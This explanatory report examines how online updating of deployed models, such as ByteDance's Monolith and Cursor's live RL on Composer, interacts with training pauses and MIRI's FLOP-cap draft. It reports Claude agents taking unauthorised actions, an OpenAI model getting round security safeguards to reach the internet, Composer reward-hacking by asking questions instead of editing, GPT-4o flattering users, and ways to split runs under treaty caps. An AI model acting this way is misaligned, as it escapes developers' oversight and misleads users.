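# Continual learning and online updating of deployed AI models under a training pause

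## What a training pause stops, and what happens to a model after release

A training pause is a commitment, rule or agreement under which an AI developer temporarily stops some or all training of frontier models (the most capable models of their day). Most proposals for a pause assume that a company gathers data and chips, runs a very large computation for weeks or months, and then has a finished model. Continual learning fits this assumption poorly, because the model goes on learning throughout its working life while retaining what it learned before. Its most direct form is online updating, in which a developer changes a model already in service at short intervals, using data from its current use, such as conversations, users' ratings, or the records of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves).

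How much a training pause restricts continual learning after release depends on what training does to a model and which part of training the pause covers.

### Weights and gradient updates

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input into an output. Along the way, the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes more than a trillion. The code around the weights is short and similar across models. Nearly all the differences between models, such as their knowledge of French, their skill at programming and the way they turn down requests, are in the weights. The weights start out as random numbers, which training adjusts automatically.

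Training does this in small steps called gradient updates. The developer first needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's output is on some examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An update moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

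w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

A network with one weight can illustrate the arithmetic of a training update. Suppose the model computes w × x, the weight w is 2, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 6. The model's output is 4, and the squared error is (4 − 6)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight will reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.05, the update raises the weight by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 2.4. The output becomes 4.8 and the error falls to 1.44. Further updates on the same example bring the weight closer to 3, where the error is zero. A developer training a language model makes many updates in succession, each of which uses a batch of examples to change billions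 of weights at once.

The formula has no term for the beginning or end of training. An update in the first hour of training and an update on yesterday's conversations a year after release are the same operation on different data. Developers mark stages by saving checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. They can test a checkpoint, deploy it, return to it if later training goes wrong, or start further training from it.

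### From pre-training to release

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it falls from 2.3 to about 0.1 as that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Lowering the loss across trillions of tokens leads the model to encode a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning in its weights, because all of these help with prediction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that pre-training alone can last for months, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

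Post-training is any weight-changing training that comes after. Some of it is fine-tuning, where the developer continues with much the same kind of loss on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning. Here the model makes an attempt at a task inside an environment, for instance a programming exercise that comes with automatic tests, and the attempt earns a score, the reward. The update then makes well-rewarded attempts more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. In its simplest version:

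w_new = w_old + η · (R − b) · ∇ log p(attempt)

R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and p(attempt) is the probability the model gave to its attempt. When an attempt scores above the baseline, the update changes the weights to make that attempt more likely. Unlike pre-training text, this data does not exist until the model produces it. A company can use the same reinforcement learning calculation to train a model from use by replacing the practice exercises with customers' real tasks and the test score with customers' reactions.

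Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The network computes probabilities for the next token from the user's text, and the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This process uses the weights but doesn't change them. Earlier text can affect later answers in the same conversation because it is part of the input.

The stages differ greatly in how much computation they take, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, while inference takes about two because it needs no gradient. By that rule, a network with 100 billion weights, all active on every token, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train on 10 trillion tokens. Updating it on 10 million tokens of new conversation takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth as much.

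A company usually pre-trains a model, post-trains it, tests a checkpoint, and releases that checkpoint. The released model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the company serves it to users. Improvements arrive as a new version with a new name. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This practice helps testers as well as customers, because a safety test of a checkpoint remains informative for as long as that checkpoint is in service.

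However, a new version does not always require new pre-training. Developers often post-train an existing pre-trained model further. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model it had finished pre-training the year before. All the checkpoints that descend from one pre-trained model form a lineage, and a lineage can keep improving for some time after pre-training ends.

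### Three forms of pause

One way to pause training is for companies or states to agree on a number of FLOP that nobody's training may exceed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, has drafted an international agreement of this kind. A cap is attractive in practice because the developer can calculate the FLOP before a run begins, from the number of weights and tokens, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the resulting model will be. Very large runs also need very large numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. But the agreement has to specify whether updates count separately or are added to earlier training. An update a millionth the size of the original run will fall under almost any cap if it is counted separately, but the total may exceed the cap if all earlier training is included.

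A company can also make a conditional promise to stop. It names in advance a dangerous capability, such as serious help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards it would need before handling a model with that capability. If the capability arrives first, the company delays development or release until the safeguards are ready. Several AI companies have put such promises into their safety policies since 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains a much looser one. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Because the trigger is a capability or a belief, not the size of a training run, a conditional promise could in principle apply to a model that gains the capability from updates after its release. But someone would have to notice the new capability, and a company that tests each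 model only once, before release, might miss it.

In the narrowest form of training pause, a company names one run that it was about to start and delays it. Its other work, including other training, continues unless the company says otherwise. Anthropic chose this form in November 2026.

### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He called for outside evaluators inside each company and for coordination first among democracies and then worldwide, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but questioned whether the industry should be left to police itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that the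 field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

On 30 November Amodei announced in the second essay that Anthropic, which had planned to start pre-training its next model that month, would wait at least six weeks, until January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the delay had two main purposes, to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. He also wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is not good enough, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It has also held back the general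 release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful use, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on improving later ones.

In the same essay, however, Amodei calls a general stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. He argues for the delay on the grounds that six weeks is a lot to give up when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

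Six weeks is a fair measure of lost competitive position, but it may greatly overstate how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research and development, and Rojas reports a footnote in which Amodei expects that work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI will advance, and found a median delay of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, and any such figure depends heavily on assumptions about where progress comes from. His group also wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, so it has no reason to overstate what this pause achieves. Even so, the direction of the result is hard to dispute. If the research that improves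 models continues, postponing one large training run delays dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the postponement.

Amodei specified pre-training when he announced that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model". Neither Rojas nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports any rule about post-training or updates to released models during those weeks. Rojas adds that nothing in the essay suggested that Anthropic would withdraw or alter the models it now sells. Customers can presumably expect those models to stay frozen through the winter because freezing is customary, though the pre-training delay does not require it.

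Readers noticed the gap within hours. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training a new generation and would now spend its time and computation on post-training it, as it would have done anyway. Archimedes had no evidence for this, and another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if the company were using such a public statement as cover, someone would blow the whistle. But there might be nothing to expose, because a company that post-trains an existing model throughout December has still kept its word about pre-training.

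A pause can also cover post-training, if the company says so. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It did so after three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its agents took unauthorised actions. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained access to the internet. Unlike the November delay, Anthropic's summer pause left pre-training alone, but it covered a kind of training that the November announcement does not mention. Both the summer pause and the November delay concerned models that had not yet been released to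 the public.

If a training pause has no rules for models after release, the omission matters little as long as those models stay frozen. But suppose a company postpones its next pre-training run until January and, every night until then, applies a few hundred gradient updates to its deployed model, using data from that day's customer interactions. It has started no new pre-training, and each night's updates use a minute fraction of the compute of the original run. Yet by January the weights are no longer those the company tested and released in November, so it is unclear whether training has stopped.

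## How deployed models are updated from use

The nightly updates in that example are hypothetical, but some companies already do something similar. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, updates parts of its recommendation models every minute. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has updated a language model several times a day based on its users' reactions. Most developers of large language models still release separate versions months apart.

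People use "continual learning" for all of these. They differ in how often the deployed weights change, what signal drives the change, and whether the model keeps its earlier abilities.

In periodic retraining, a company trains a new version over weeks or months, tests it and swaps it for the old one. The training signal can come from any source, including stored conversations, paid experts and automatic tests, and the developer can protect earlier abilities by mixing old examples in with the new. Online updating changes the model within minutes or hours, using signals from current users. It doesn't have to preserve earlier abilities, whereas continual learning in the strict sense does. A model that gets better at current users' requests but loses abilities it had last year is therefore updating online without learning continually.

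### Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or adverts a person sees next. They have a strong reason to update quickly, because a user's interests can shift within minutes, whereas language changes slowly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system ByteDance built to track these shifts.

Monolith starts with ordinary training, a single pass through stored records, and continues training on live data after deployment. When a user clicks on or likes something, a program matches the action to a record of the data the system had when it showed the item, and the pair becomes a training example. Some matches take days because a user may wait that long before buying a product. The training machines use these examples to update their own copy of the weights and regularly send the changes to the machines that serve users.

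ByteDance's Monolith updates a deployed model's weights on two schedules. Most of the weights are in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user and each item. A minute's traffic affects only a small share of the rows, so Monolith sends just those rows to the deployed model every minute. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed rows come to about 400 megabytes, while a whole model usually takes up several terabytes. The remaining weights form a neural network that every prediction passes through. They change slowly, and ByteDance copies them to the deployed model once a day, when traffic is lowest. Users therefore get predictions from a mixture of newer and older weights, but this did no noticeable harm.

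To measure how much more frequent updating helps, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the first five days of a seven-day public dataset of advert clicks, then fed it the last two days in order. They scored the model by the chance, in per cent, that it ranked a randomly chosen clicked advert above an unclicked one. A model that stopped learning after day five scored about 79.4. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66, every hour to 79.78, and every half-hour to 79.80. Most of the gain came with five-hourly updates, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing. A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed a far larger advantage over batch training, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. But Liu and colleagues do not say how old the batch-trained model was, so it is hard to know how much of that advantage came from more frequent updating.

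Monolith does not do continual learning in the strict sense. It deletes the rows of users and items that have been inactive for a set period, because old rows take up memory and rarely improve predictions. ByteDance also saves a full copy of the training machines' weights only once a day, because it found that losing a day of updates on one machine hardly affected quality. It therefore has no complete checkpoint of most of the versions that people use during the day.

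### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor first used online updating on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's predicted next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept or reject each suggestion it shows almost immediately.

The company's problem was that too many suggestions were unwanted. GitHub's rival product Copilot had dealt with this by adding a small separate model that scored each suggestion and hid those below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change the weights of Tab itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

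0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion below that point. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible follow-up edits elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures suggest that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If so, programmers got about as much useful help as before, with fewer interruptions.

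### The Composer loop

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent: it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor trains it first in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that such environments can imitate a programmer's computer well but imitate the programmer badly. Training on real sessions removes the need to imitate either. One cycle runs as follows:

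1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
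5. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint and starts collecting again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so people can use several versions of Composer in one day, all with the same name.

Much of the work of updating a deployed model is moving its weights between machines. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026. A statement quoted by Willison (2026) confirms that it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said the model has a trillion weights, about 30 billion of them active at a time. One full copy takes up about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplies the infrastructure, explained in the same interview that many stored values don't change from one training step to the next,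 so a file of only the changes may be 20 times smaller than the full model. A server needs to pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load it. Dzhulgakov was describing the simulated stage of training, but Cassano said the live loop uses the same technology.

### Why the data must be nearly on-policy

Cursor hurries because of the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Averaged over many attempts, the reinforcement learning update given earlier follows the gradient of the expected reward, written here without the baseline:

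∇J(w) = E[ R · ∇ log p_w(attempt) ]

R is again the reward, J is its expected value, E means the average, and p_w is the probability under the weights w. The equation holds only if the attempts in the average came from the model with those same weights, in which case the data is called on-policy. Once Cursor updates the weights, all of its existing records come from an older model.

Suppose the old checkpoint wrote a test before editing the code in one session out of 100, and the new one does so in 30 out of 100. The old records contain little evidence about something the model now does often. A developer could correct for this by giving the single old example 30 times its normal weight, but then one user's odd reaction would count as much as 30 people's. This problem gets worse the more the model differs from the one that produced the data.

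For this reason, Cursor deploys each checkpoint to users before it trains the next. With Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's reward is noisy even when the data is fresh, so each update needs a large batch. They add that stale data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

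Collecting fresh data wastes computing time. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the live loop leaves GPUs, the chips that do the training, idle for long periods. In simulation, the model can keep producing attempts while the training machines work on earlier ones, and engineers can tolerate slightly old data. Simulation also lets them run 16 or 128 attempts at one task and compare the results, whereas a customer's request yields a single attempt. Experiments that go wrong in the live loop also hurt real customers.

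A harder limit is that users won't give feedback on a model they don't want to use, so Composer has to be good before online updating can start. Cassano said the method can't create a model from scratch, and Dzhulgakov called it the "cherry on top". For now, online updating at Cursor depends on extensive earlier training by Cursor and, for Composer 2, by Moonshot.

The cycle may also get longer. Most users now respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for half a day gets no feedback until its user returns. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be less frequent and more informative, because users will judge finished work.

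### Results and reward hacking

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. With the updated model, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but a company that updates several times a day could accumulate many of them. The post doesn't include the number of update cycles behind the figures, so the rate of improvement can't be calculated. Lasting edits and satisfied users are also close to what the training rewards, so the test is good evidence that the loop works as intended but weak evidence about any ability that users' reactions don't capture.

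Rewards taken from users can also go wrong, most often through reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in a way its developers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

One problem with Cursor's updates to Composer involved tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so those attempts received no reward, positive or negative. On hard tasks, valid attempts often failed and received a negative reward, which made them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to one, invalid calls became more common on the tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

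In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. A risky edit could lower the score, but a clarifying question could not, because it produced no code to judge. Composer began asking questions instead of making difficult edits. This was harder to recognise as a fault because some questions are useful. Nothing in the reward discouraged it, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

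Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while a real user who wants a job done will object. The argument has some merit, but it assumes that users' objections affect the reward. In both of these cases, they did so only after Cursor's staff had found the flaw and rewritten the rule. What users reward in the moment may also differ from what is good for them, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users.

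### Catastrophic forgetting

Even with a sound reward, training a network on something new can damage unrelated skills it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks.

A model with two weights can show how training on a new task breaks an old one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. The old task has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 2, which the model gets. The new task has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 3. Training on the new task alone changes only w₁, because the second input is zero, and w₁ rises to 3. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old task is 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training did not find them because it included no examples of the old task, which would have pushed w₂ down. In Monolith, updating one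 user's row leaves every other row unchanged, but most weights in a language model are not separated in this way.

Researchers measure forgetting by training a model on several tasks in turn and testing it on all of them after each stage. For each earlier task, they take the model's final accuracy minus its accuracy just after learning that task, then average the differences. If a model scored 80% on a task after learning it and 60% at the end, that task contributes −20 points.

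*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a language model, including some that change only its instructions or adjust weights for a single input. The main comparisons all use Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. One experiment trained it on using software tools, then on questions about company finances, then on biology, with 500 examples of each. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. This method trains the model on new material while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version.

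The same method, self-distillation, failed when the facts changed. The researchers used four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to test whether a model could learn the facts that had changed and retain the rest. Under self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale that runs to 1. With a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, the model learned some of the new facts without losing the old ones. But GRPO made the model worse at predicting from annual reports whether a company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, an outcome that is mostly noise.

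These experiments bear directly on learning from customers, whose reactions are a less reliable signal than a fact checked against Wikipedia but surely a more reliable one than a month's movement in a share price. How much a deployed model gains or loses will depend on how reliable its feedback is within that range. The experiments used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and larger models may behave differently.

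*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also describes full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, as often too expensive and unrealistic for frequent updates. Cursor does it every few hours with a far larger model, helped by tens of thousands of GPUs and heavy traffic. Cursor also has fewer abilities to preserve. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company cares only about software engineering inside its own product and wants to use all of the model's capacity for it. If Composer became worse at writing poetry, Cursor could reasonably ignore it. The developer of a general assistant updated this often would have to check poetry, medicine, law, dozens of languages and the refusal of dangerous requests several times a day, after each update.

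### How far online updating has spread

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, say current language models are "largely static" because of forgetting. This is probably not the only reason. Training in batches also keeps chips busy and gives the developer time to mix in old examples, filter new ones and test the result properly. Filtering matters for safety as well as quality. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that learns after release could become unsafe if malicious users feed it harmful data or if later learning accidentally undoes its safety training. They list continual learning among the problems that may emerge in the coming years.

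Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call Cursor's approach unusual. They write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model only every few months.

The Grok models of 2026 follow this slower pattern, even though users' work went into them. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens of developers and agents at work in Cursor's editor. This was learning from deployment on a very large scale, but it was done in a batch and produced a new model. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes a further long period of training, followed by fine-tuning on examples generated by Grok 4.5 and then reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI released the result in August under its own version number, and the announcement mentions no updates from live use. Cursor reports that the two companies started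 again from a new, larger base model for Grok 4.7.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). SpaceX, which trains frontier models in long, separate runs, now also owns the team that learned to update a deployed agent every five hours. Cursor's product names do little to distinguish new training runs from updates to a deployed model. Composer 1.5 referred to many successive sets of weights, while Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which Cursor presents as two models, were both built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

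## What counts as one training run

The number of training runs Cursor has done depends heavily on what counts as one run. If all of Cursor's training on top of the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint is a single run, then Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are two points in that run. If each five-hour cycle is a separate run, Cursor could complete 1,752 runs in a year.

A rule on training runs has to define both what counts as training and where one run ends and the next begins. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would cap the FLOP of training runs worldwide, defines training well but leaves the boundary between runs largely undefined.

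### Whether an activity is training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition of states led by the United States and China. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or another search or learning method. Examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and iterative self-play, in which a model repeatedly plays against itself and trains on the results.

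By this definition, Cursor's five-hour cycle is training. So are ByteDance's minute-by-minute changes to its embedding tables, because the rows in those tables are parameters. An update counts even if the model is already in service or the data comes from customers. Ordinary inference is not training. Scher and colleagues also treat prompting, which changes only the model's instructions, as distinct from training.

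A few operations are harder to classify. Companies often quantise a model before serving it, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster. This changes nearly every weight, but plain rounding doesn't optimise anything. A company can also merge two models by averaging their weights. A single average involves no search, but a company that tries fifty mixtures and keeps the best one is presumably searching. These cases hardly matter for online updating, because a developer who applies gradient updates to a deployed model is clearly training it under the draft.

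### The MIRI thresholds

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. From 10²² FLOP up to the relevant cap, a run needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval and have no oversight.

These thresholds are low by present standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars, and DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much computation. MIRI chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model. A developer can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, which may be too late.

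The draft defines post-training unusually broadly, to include training of any kind on a model that existed before the agreement took effect, as well as the usual training after pre-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that people will keep using these models, since many have downloadable weights, and aim only to prevent "large modifications". An old model's earlier training therefore doesn't count toward the cap, and each new run can use up to 10²³ FLOP. The same rule could apply to a developer who was halfway through pre-training when the agreement took effect. If the half-trained checkpoint already counts as an AI, the rest of its pre-training falls under the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP.

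However, both caps apply to a single run, and none of the articles that define, limit or verify training has a rule for adding successive runs together. *Article IV* of a parallel treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, has the same run-by-run wording.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model under the agreement with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the general cap, then does ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, just below the post-training cap. No run has broken a limit, yet the model has received 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, nearly twice the general cap. The inspectors could refuse to approve some of these runs. But if the developer divides the same post-training into a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, it no longer needs their approval or has to keep to the approved techniques.

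Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this. They describe the limit elsewhere as one on "total training FLOP", and MIRI explains that under the thresholds people may post-train older models "up to" the cap, which reads more naturally as a total for each model. The mention of iterative self-play also gives some support to treating a stream of updates as one run. In self-play, a model produces data, trains on it, and produces more data with its new weights. Cursor's cycle follows the same steps, with customers supplying the tasks. But a company could reply that a self-play program runs by itself until it finishes, while each of the company's cycles ends with a test, a decision by its staff and a deployment.

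Two other provisions might cover the practice, though neither fits it well. The draft restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds. Cursor has a legitimate reason for short cycles, since its data must be nearly on-policy, but a company trying to evade the thresholds could give the same reason. The draft's first article commits states not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards artificial superintelligence. That could cover a long stream of updates, but states would then have to argue about how capable the model had become, and MIRI chose FLOP thresholds to avoid waiting for evidence of capability.

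The drafters barred states from breaking up clusters of chips, or rotating small stocks of chips between sites, to escape monitoring. The articles on training have no matching rule against splitting up a computation. One would be easy to add, since the coalition's technical body can propose new definitions and its inspectors would already be checking total chip use at declared data centres. The drafters would still have to decide which updates count toward the same total.

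### A worked example

A calculation with assumed figures shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose a company updates a deployed model every five hours. The model has 30 billion active parameters, like Composer 2, and each cycle uses 2 billion tokens of training data. Cursor has disclosed only that it collects billions of tokens per cycle, so the second figure is a guess at the right scale. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one cycle takes

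6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Each cycle uses about a twenty-eighth of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. If each cycle is a separate run, the company can continue indefinitely without approaching any threshold. If all the cycles count as one run, the total passes the monitoring level after 28 cycles, or about six days. It passes the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP after 278 cycles, or 58 days, reaches about 6.3 × 10²³ after a year, and passes 10²⁴ after around 19 months.

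The total also depends on whether it includes the computation used to produce the training data. In online updating, much of that data is the model's own output, and generating it by inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For 2 billion tokens, including this would add 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per cycle.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation the Commission interprets the Act as including in that total. A developer that trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible must count the computation used to generate the data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that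 generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Developers don't have to count safety evaluations, the training of separate reward models, or research that helps only by teaching their staff something.

The table applies these choices to the assumed five-hour cycle. The last row follows the Commission's example and is based on the assumption that the company generates ten tokens for each one it trains on.

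| What the company counts | FLOP per cycle | Passes 10²² after | Passes 10²³ after | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 28 cycles (6 days) | 278 cycles (58 days) | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Training, and generating the data used | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 21 cycles (4 days) | 209 cycles (44 days) | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Training, and generating all data, including discarded data | 1.56 × 10²¹ | 7 cycles (1.5 days) | 65 cycles (14 days) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

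Counting only the data the company used raises the total by a third, slightly more than the 30% error the Commission allows in developers' estimates. Including discarded data raises the total more than fourfold and takes the company past 10²⁴ FLOP in about four and a half months.

It is unclear whether the Commission's rule covers answers written for customers. A company would have generated those anyway, and if they all count as training, a company that gains customers will appear to be training more even if its weights change no faster. MIRI's draft doesn't settle the point either. Inference alone doesn't optimise parameters, but in a reinforcement learning loop one could reasonably call it part of the process that does.

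An outsider could also overestimate a run's compute by counting all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones. Composer 2 has a trillion parameters, and using that number in the formula would give 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for a single cycle, enough to require monitoring. But the Commission gives the six-FLOP formula only for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a model like Composer 2, the formula should use the 30 billion active parameters. A company can't reduce its FLOP count by using lower-precision arithmetic, because both MIRI and the Commission count low-precision operations in full.

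Updates of this size don't need a large data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft would leave unmonitored, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. At that speed, one cycle would take a little over six hours. Sixteen chips have enough memory to train a dense model with 30 billion weights, but not a model with a trillion. A small company could therefore almost keep up the assumed schedule on unmonitored hardware.

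### Four cases for testing a boundary

A rule-maker could define one training run as a single computing job, a single released version, a whole lineage (a model and all the versions derived from it), or everything a developer trains in a given period. Four cases show how these definitions differ.

In the simplest case, a company stops a pre-training run in November and resumes it from the saved checkpoint in January. The second case is the five-hour cycle. In the third, a company keeps a separate version of one model for each of 1,000 customers and keeps training each one on that customer's data. Some developers want to work roughly like this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that the start-up Noeri has raised $110 million to build many specialised models that keep learning, each suited to a particular place, group of people or problem.

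The last case is fictional and comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain. In the story, by January 2027 OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2 almost continuously, using reinforcement learning on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day it replaces the weights with a newer version, trained on data that the previous day's version generated. The story describes Agent-2 as built "to never really finish training". Agent-2 isn't an example of learning from customers, because it learns mostly from practice tasks, synthetic data and recordings of paid workers.

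| | By computing job | By released version | By lineage | By developer, per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run stopped in November and resumed in January | Two runs | One | One | Divided between two years' totals |
| Five-hour cycle, for a year | 1,752 runs | One or 1,752 | One, with a growing total | One total |
| 1,000 customer versions | At least 1,000 runs | One or 1,000 | One, with 1,000 branches | One total, if the developer does the training |
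| Agent-2 in *AI 2027* | 365 runs a year, or one if the job never stops | None until OpenBrain releases it | One, with no end | One total |

### Computing jobs and released versions

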